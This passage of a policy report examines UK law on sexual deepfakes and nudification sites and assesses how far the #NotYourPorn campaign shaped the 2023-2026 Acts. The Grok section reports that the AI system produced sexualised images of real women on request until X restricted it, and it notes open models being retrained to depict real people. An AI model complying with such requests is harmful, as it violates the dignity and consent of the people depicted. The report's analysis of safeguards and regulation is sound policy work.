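Many nudification sites also use the same technical suppliers. Cloudflare, which delivers web pages and protects sites from attack, served 104 of the 181 sites in ISD's study, and Vercel served 28. ISD stresses that such companies may not know what their customers do. If either company refused these customers, it would disrupt much of the market, but operators can move to another supplier quickly. The tool offence is unlikely to force the companies to refuse them. A service that only keeps temporary copies to speed up delivery has to act when the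 original has gone or a court or other authority orders removal, and knowing what the site does is not enough to trigger that duty.

Payment firms probably have less power over nudification sites than they had over Pornhub. ISD saw the names of Stripe, Square or PayPal on dozens of sites but did not establish whether the sites could take payments through them. Some card payments went through cryptocurrency intermediaries, which makes it harder for banks to see what the customer is buying. One site with more than a million visitors a month recruited people to take payments through their personal accounts and promised them $1,000 to $5,000 a month. Losing card payments would inconvenience such a site, but it already has another way to collect money.

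### Safeguards in general-purpose image generators

Grok is a useful test of safeguards because one company controlled the system and changed it while researchers were collecting its output. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European research group AI Forensics, examines a sample of 20,000 images that Grok posted on X between 25 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. The group did not select the images for sexual content. In 53% of them people wore minimal clothing, and 81% of those people were women. The 53% includes images of people in bikinis, so it is not a count of illegal images. But 95% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies to other users, which suggests that few users were editing pictures of themselves.

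X limited image generation to paying subscribers on 9 January. By 13 and 14 January, the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen below 10%. The charge alone probably doesn't explain this drop, since it would reduce the number of requests without obviously changing what people asked for. On 15 January X said it had introduced measures to stop Grok from making intimate images of people, and some of these may already have been working. Interest was also fading, as ISD found that most requests to alter women's pictures came before 12 January. Users still made more than 33,000 such requests in February and 15,000 in March, but Grok appeared to have stopped complying. X's safeguards therefore seem to have worked fairly well once the company chose to use them.

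They did not extend to Grok's own app and website, which AI Forensics says produced full nudity and sexual acts, far more explicit than anything Grok posted on X. The group says people could still use Grok to sexualise individuals on 20 January. It also criticises the subscription rule for making money from the feature instead of removing it. One argument for the rule is that payment records make users easier to trace, but this only helps if the police look for them.

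Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, began a parallel one. Ofcom also brought forward its decision on requiring platforms to use hash matching, which detects copies of images already on a list. Hash matching can limit the spread of a known deepfake but can't detect one that Grok has just made. Levitt told peers that the government would make the creation offence a priority offence under the Online Safety Act. Platforms would then have to assess and reduce the risk of people using their services to commit it, as well as remove images after a complaint.

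The government has been more reluctant to impose general duties on AI developers. In January a minister told the Lords that the law should regulate nearly all AI "at the point of use", according to Parallel Parliament's *Social Media* (2026). This approach spares developers from answering for every possible misuse of a system with many good uses. But it also lets a company release a system like Grok without first showing that it will refuse obvious requests for illegal images. The same minister promised a legal defence for selected experts who test AI models for this failure, since the testing could itself break the law.

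Baroness Kidron proposed a stricter approach to images of child sexual abuse, under which providers of general-purpose systems would have to assess the risk that people would use them to make such images. Parallel Parliament records that Lord Clement-Jones supported her because the bill banned only models designed for the purpose. The Lords rejected the amendment by 145 votes to 121, according to UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). Later that month, peers voted for new offences of creating or providing an AI chatbot that can make illegal content. The government's own amendment gave ministers power to change the Online Safety Act to deal with harm from AI tools, the House of Commons Library (2026) reports. When the bill became law in April, MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) said that chatbots were set to come under the rules on illegal content.

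Such rules work best for systems that a company runs on its own computers, because it can refuse requests. They do much less about image models such as Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download and run without the safeguards. Users can also cheaply retrain these models to depict a particular person, using a handful of photographs. ISD cites research that found nearly 35,000 models retrained to depict real people available to download, mostly from public marketplaces. Someone who adapts a model to produce fake nudes could commit the tool offence, since "adapts" is one of the acts in section 66I. The company that released the original model for general use probably would not.

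## How far the campaign shaped UK law

Between 2023 and 2026 Parliament passed three Acts that deal with sexual deepfakes. #NotYourPorn campaigned throughout, and the coalition describes several of the changes as its wins. Ministers, peers and academics explain these changes differently, and some of the ideas behind them are older than the coalition.

### The law from 2022 to 2026

When Isaacs spoke to the BBC in October 2022, sharing an intimate image was a crime in England and Wales only if the sender meant to cause distress. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, had already recommended changing this. Its *Taking, making and sharing intimate images without consent* says that the Ministry of Justice asked for a review in 2019 and that the final report was published on 7 July 2022. The Commission wanted the law to cover everyone who intentionally takes or shares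 such an image without consent, "regardless of motivation", as SCL's *Law Commission proposes reforms to protect victims of intimate image abuse* (2022) put it. The Law Commission reported that its recommendations also covered sharing deepfakes and "nudified" images, and that the government promised in November 2022 to implement the recommendations.

The Online Safety Act 2023 made it a crime to share a real or fabricated intimate image without consent, and prosecutors did not have to prove a motive. Making a sexual deepfake and keeping it remained legal. The Conservative government proposed to ban that too, but its plan lapsed when it called the 2024 general election.

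Labour delivered the ban promised in its manifesto through section 138 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. To prove the creation offence, prosecutors must show that the person depicted did not consent and that the defendant did not reasonably believe she had. They have six months to bring a case once they have enough evidence, up to a limit of three years after the offence. This helps victims who discover a deepfake long after someone made it. The offence came into force on 6 February 2026 under *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026).

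The Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. Besides the tool offence, it creates offences of taking intimate images without consent and of copying ones that the victim shared only temporarily. It also extends the time limit for prosecuting people who share images, and lets courts order offenders to delete them. Platforms must remove images within 48 hours of a report.

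These criminal offences apply mainly in England and Wales. Bailie writes that by August 2026 Scotland had consulted on a similar offence of creating sexual deepfakes, and Northern Ireland's justice minister planned to add one to a bill.

### The five demands

The coalition published its five demands in June 2024, before Jodie joined, and addressed them to whichever party won the election. At the public launch in September, Michael said the demands came from survivors' needs and were "an absolute minimum", according to the End Violence Against Women Coalition (2024). The table compares the End Violence Against Women Coalition's full text of the demands with what followed.

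| Demand in June 2024 | What followed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal laws based on consent, covering making, taking, sharing and soliciting intimate images, with published data on prosecutions | New offences of sharing, making and taking images, and of asking for a deepfake | Mostly met |
| A civil claim for damages, and civil court orders to delete, remove or block images | Deletion orders, but only after a criminal conviction | Mostly unmet |
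| Better sex and relationships education, a public awareness campaign and a compulsory course for offenders | A government promise on education in its strategy on violence against women and girls | Partly promised |
| Long-term money for support services, including 10% of the Digital Services Tax and 10% of fines on tech companies | More money for the Revenge Porn Helpline in 2025, for one year | Mostly unmet |
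| An Online Abuse Commission, "safety by design", and measures to keep removed images from returning | No commission; the creation offence became a priority offence, and the 48-hour duty covers copies | Partly met |

The coalition was most successful when it asked for new criminal offences. These cost the government relatively little to create, whereas a new commission or court system needs staff and a budget. The coalition warned in its demands that criminal law would "not work in isolation", so counting new offences overstates its success by its own standard.

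Ministers explicitly rejected some of the missing measures. In March 2025 the House of Commons Women and Equalities Committee proposed making it a crime to possess intimate images of someone who had not consented, according to SCL's *Tackling non-consensual intimate image abuse* (2025). The government refused in May. It also rejected longer time limits for prosecutions, a fast civil process for removing images, and a requirement for internet infrastructure companies to act against material hosted abroad. The End Violence Against Women Coalition (2025) called the response "a missed opportunity".

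The government later conceded on time limits, which the 2026 Act extends, but not on civil courts. Levitt told peers in March 2026 that "we cannot do that today", according to Parallel Parliament. A victim who wants the pictures removed without going to the police still has to rely mainly on the platforms.

The 2024 demands do not include a ban on nudification apps. The closest demand, "safety by design", would apply to tech companies in general and would not make it a crime to supply a tool. On 6 February 2026, in the End Violence Against Women Coalition's *Survivors and campaigners welcome new deepfake law* (2026), the coalition complained of loopholes and asked for "a real ban", but the government had already committed to a ban. The coalition may have helped to widen the final wording, but the Revenge Porn Helpline had raised the same problem.

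Other organisations have a better claim to have influenced the ban on nudification tools. The Internet Watch Foundation had pressed for one, and the Children's Commissioner described the amendments on these tools as directly related to her work. Both took up the issue because of the abuse of children, whereas #NotYourPorn and its partners mainly sought changes to the law on images of adults.

### The change from intent to consent

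The coalition's strongest claim to have influenced the law is over the wording of the creation offence. In January 2025 the government proposed an offence that would have required proof that the maker wanted to cause harm, distress or humiliation, or to get sexual gratification. Within about a week it agreed to drop this requirement and rely on consent alone, according to the End Violence Against Women Coalition's *Government U-turn on deepfakes offence* (2025).

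The change mattered in cases like Gorkem's. Under the first proposal, he could have argued that he made his commissioned videos only for the money. Prosecutors would have had to prove intent, although the coalition said this burden would fall on victims. Either way, a victim would have lost out if the case failed for lack of proof.

By July 2022, women's rights campaigners had "long been clear" about the need for a consent-based law, according to the End Violence Against Women Coalition's *Law Commission reforms would strengthen protections for women and girls online* (2022). The Law Commission also favoured a consent-based approach to taking and sharing intimate images, and the Online Safety Act had already applied one to sharing. The coalition was asking ministers to extend this accepted principle to making deepfakes.

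Baroness Owen, a Conservative peer, did most of the work in Parliament. She introduced her own bill in 2024 to ban taking, creating and soliciting intimate images without consent. At its main debate on 13 December she asked the justice minister, Lord Ponsonby, to promise that a government offence would not require proof of intent. He replied that victims never have to prove intent, which did not answer her question, and he declined to support the bill. The exchange appears in Parallel Parliament's *Non-Consensual Sexually Explicit Images and Videos (Offences) Bill [HL] Debate* (2024).

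Owen then proposed amendments to the government's data bill. SWGfL says ministers first rejected her consent-based approach because of concerns about freedom of expression, but the amendment had cross-party support in the Lords. In *Victory for Consent-Based Deepfake Abuse Law*, McGlynn (2025) says she helped Owen draft the amendments and wrote a briefing on human rights that helped change the government's mind.

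McGlynn is describing her own success, but other evidence gives her account some support. Freedom of expression is a human rights question, so her briefing addressed the objection ministers had raised. In the Lords, Lord Browne called her evidence on the harm of creating images "overwhelmingly persuasive", according to Durham University. Owen's support among peers probably mattered at least as much. A few days after the change, peers backed her by 302 to 132 on making prison sentences available and by 318 to 130 on removing a "reasonable excuse" defence, as Northern Times' *Lords inflict two defeats on Government over new deepfake porn offence* reports. Those votes came too late to explain the change, but they suggest that ministers would have lost if they had insisted on intent.

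The ban on asking for a deepfake has a clearer origin. Owen told peers that this part of her bill was inspired by her work with Jodie, whose best friend had posted pictures of her online and invited strangers to turn them into pornography. Ponsonby argued in December that a separate offence was unnecessary because encouraging someone to commit a crime is already a crime. But the existing law was less useful if the person making the image lived abroad, where making it might be legal.

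The government gave way on this in the new year. Ponsonby attributed the concession to the "strength of feeling" in the Lords. Durham University's *Changing the law on explicit deepfakes* (2025) attributes it to a briefing by McGlynn and her colleague Gemma Davies, an expert on how criminal law applies across borders. Both could be true, with pressure from peers giving ministers a reason to look for a solution and the briefing showing them how one could work.

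The coalition therefore deserves some credit for the creation offence, mostly because of Jodie's testimony and McGlynn's legal work. #NotYourPorn's contribution to either is much harder to identify.

### The petition and the Grok scandal

Jodie's petition had 73,000 signatures when campaigners took it to Downing Street. According to the End Violence Against Women Coalition's *Campaign win tech platforms must remove abusive images within 48 hours* (2026), the petition was "instrumental" in creating the new laws.

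The dates make the campaign's influence difficult to assess. It already had nearly 70,000 supporters in January 2025. If that figure refers to the petition, most people who signed did so before the government accepted a consent-based offence, and ministers could have taken notice. But the campaigners delivered the petition on 6 February 2026, the day the creation offence came into force, so the delivery cannot have influenced that law. No minister seems to have cited the petition as a reason for changing position.

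Public anger over Grok probably did more to determine the start date. Parliament had passed the Data (Use and Access) Act in June 2025, but the creation offence could not take effect until a minister signed regulations. Peers were asking about the regulations by November. The Grok scandal began at the end of December. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, made a statement to the Commons about it on 12 January, and the justice minister Alex Davies-Jones signed the regulations three days later.

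The signature came so soon after Kendall's statement that coincidence is unlikely, although the government may have intended to start the offence early in 2026 anyway. Levitt's official explanation for the wait, in Parallel Parliament's *Intimate Image Abuse* (2026), was that the government needed time to manage the effects of the new offence, which is a normal reason for delaying a criminal law.

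The End Violence Against Women Coalition's *Campaign win deepfake abuse offence to be brought into force* presented the decision as the result of its campaign. Its partners gave less credit to the government and, in effect, to their own campaign. Jodie said it had taken the Grok scandal "to force action", and Michael said that the law should not have needed "a year or public outrage". On their account, the coalition helped to write the offence, but the government did not bring it into force until a scandal made the delay embarrassing.

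### The 48-hour removal duty

The prime minister announced in February 2026 that platforms would have to take down intimate images within 48 hours. The coalition had listed a 48-hour deadline among its demands on 6 February, less than two weeks earlier, and claimed the announcement as a win. That is too short a time for the list to have been the main cause. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2026) mentions the announcement and an amendment by Owen, but no campaign group.

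The new duty requires platforms to have "proportionate systems and processes" designed to remove an image that a victim reports, and any copy that is the same or substantially the same, as soon as reasonably practicable and within 48 hours. Search engines have a similar duty to stop the image from appearing in their results. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue for failing to comply, and access to the service in the UK can be blocked. Some provisions of the 2026 Act had not come into force in August, and it is unclear whether this duty was among them.

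The deadline is weaker than it sounds, because the law judges a platform by its systems. A platform with good enough systems has not necessarily broken the law if it misses the deadline for one woman's picture. Owen told peers in March that Ofcom had no automatic way of finding out about a missed deadline. She wanted a fine for each violation, which could grow every 24 hours, and a way for victims to complain to Ofcom directly. Jodie said that without real enforcement the deadline "risks creating false hope", according to Westminster Brief, which published the debate.

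The minister answered that Ofcom's existing fines were large enough to deter companies. He also opposed making platforms publish their average removal times, since this could encourage them to delete lawful pictures after mistaken or malicious reports. That objection is reasonable, but it doesn't explain what a victim should do if an image is still online on the third day. In April, according to Parallel Parliament, Levitt asked peers to accept the Commons' version of the clause in place of their own.

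Owen said that the Revenge Porn Helpline already gets 90% of reported content removed, and that the other 10% is on sites that don't comply. The duty will probably speed up removals by companies that already cooperate. It will do less about the sites that don't comply unless Ofcom is willing to have them blocked.

The coalition's original demand, in 2024, was for civil courts to be able to order a named platform or person to remove a particular image, and for internet providers to block sites that refused. The government adopted a removal deadline, which the coalition had also come to support, but not the court orders that would have let a victim enforce it herself.

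Owen has the strongest claim to credit for the other measures on removal. She first called in September 2024 for courts to make offenders delete images, but ministers told her existing powers were enough. She later cited research by the journalist Shanti Das, who found that only three of 98 image-based abuse offences prosecuted in magistrates' courts over six months had led to an order depriving the offender of the material. The 2026 Act provides for deletion orders and requires courts to give reasons if they do not make one. It also requires ministers to designate a registry of known images, which follows amendments Owen won in the Lords.

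### #NotYourPorn's own share

#NotYourPorn's part in this work is on the parliamentary record. In a Commons debate on 12 November 2024, the Labour MP Kirith Entwistle cited the campaign twice. She credited #NotYourPorn and the End Violence Against Women Coalition with the argument that the government's recent change to the list of priority offences had been "merely administrative", because sharing intimate images was already on the list. She also named the campaign among the groups calling for a new law. The transcript is in StreetGuide's *Tackling Image-based Abuse* (2024).

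Entwistle's speech did not persuade the minister to adopt the coalition's five demands, and the coalition later slightly overstated what the speech covered. The End Violence Against Women Coalition's *Parliament hears call for action on deepfake sexual abuse* (2024) says she called for action on all five. She argued for three: keeping removed images offline, an online abuse commission and civil remedies. She mentioned the other two, education and funding, only to say that she had no time to discuss them.

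Owen listed #NotYourPorn among six backers of her bill in December 2024. When the bill finished its passage through the Lords in February 2025, she thanked "Elena from Not Your Porn" among the campaigners who had been with her "every step of the way". This is the best independent evidence of the campaign's influence, since Owen knew who had helped her and had no obvious reason to flatter a small organisation. But she thanked six other campaigners and experts in the same sentence and did not say what any of them had contributed.

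Ministers have said less about the campaign's influence. On 2 March 2026 Levitt paid particular tribute to Owen and said that she herself had changed her mind several times after talking to peers. She also thanked McGlynn, the Revenge Porn Helpline and Refuge, a domestic abuse charity. She did not mention #NotYourPorn then, though she named the two charities only as examples.

The campaign is also missing from the witness lists for three hearings that the Women and Equalities Committee held on the subject in 2024. Georgia Harrison, whom #NotYourPorn has supported, gave evidence at the first, *Non-consensual intimate image abuse* (2024), and the Revenge Porn Helpline and McGlynn appeared at the later two. The campaign's absence suggests that MPs looked elsewhere for expertise on the law and on getting images removed, though it could still have influenced the committee by submitting written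 evidence or helping a witness to prepare.

No provision in the three Acts can be traced to #NotYourPorn alone. Isaacs's interviews cannot explain the change to the law on sharing, because the Law Commission had recommended it three months earlier. The interviews may have made it easier for the government to accept the recommendations that November. Michael herself credited Jodie for the creation offence, saying that the law was "crafted from Jodie's experience".

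### The commercial images that the law leaves out

Sex workers such as Madelaine Thomas, whose pictures for paying clients appeared on a pornography site, object that the law leaves out commercial images that other people misuse. The creation offence does not help her, because her pictures were real. The sharing offence might, since she had agreed that only her clients could see them, but it exempts images that the person had already consented to make public. A performer who sells videos on an open website is therefore in a weaker position than Thomas when someone copies and reposts them, although she has lost control of the videos and the income from them.

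One argument for the exception is that, without it, someone who forwarded a commercially published sex scene could be prosecuted for a sexual offence when the main wrong was piracy. But a law that treats all later sharing alike does not account for a performer who agreed to publication on one site, under her own conditions, and has good reasons for not wanting the same video sent to her family or neighbours.

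The coalition's demands do not deal with it either. The 2024 text does not mention sex workers or commercial images. In February 2026 the coalition asked for a broader definition of intimate images, but its example was a woman pictured without her hijab. If #NotYourPorn pressed sex workers' case within the coalition, the published demands do not reflect it.

The creation offence also covers only one of the two victims Michael identifies in a face-swapped video. Anyone who made the video of Isaacs today would commit a crime by using her face without consent. The offence would probably not cover the performer whose body was used, because the video does not appear to show her.
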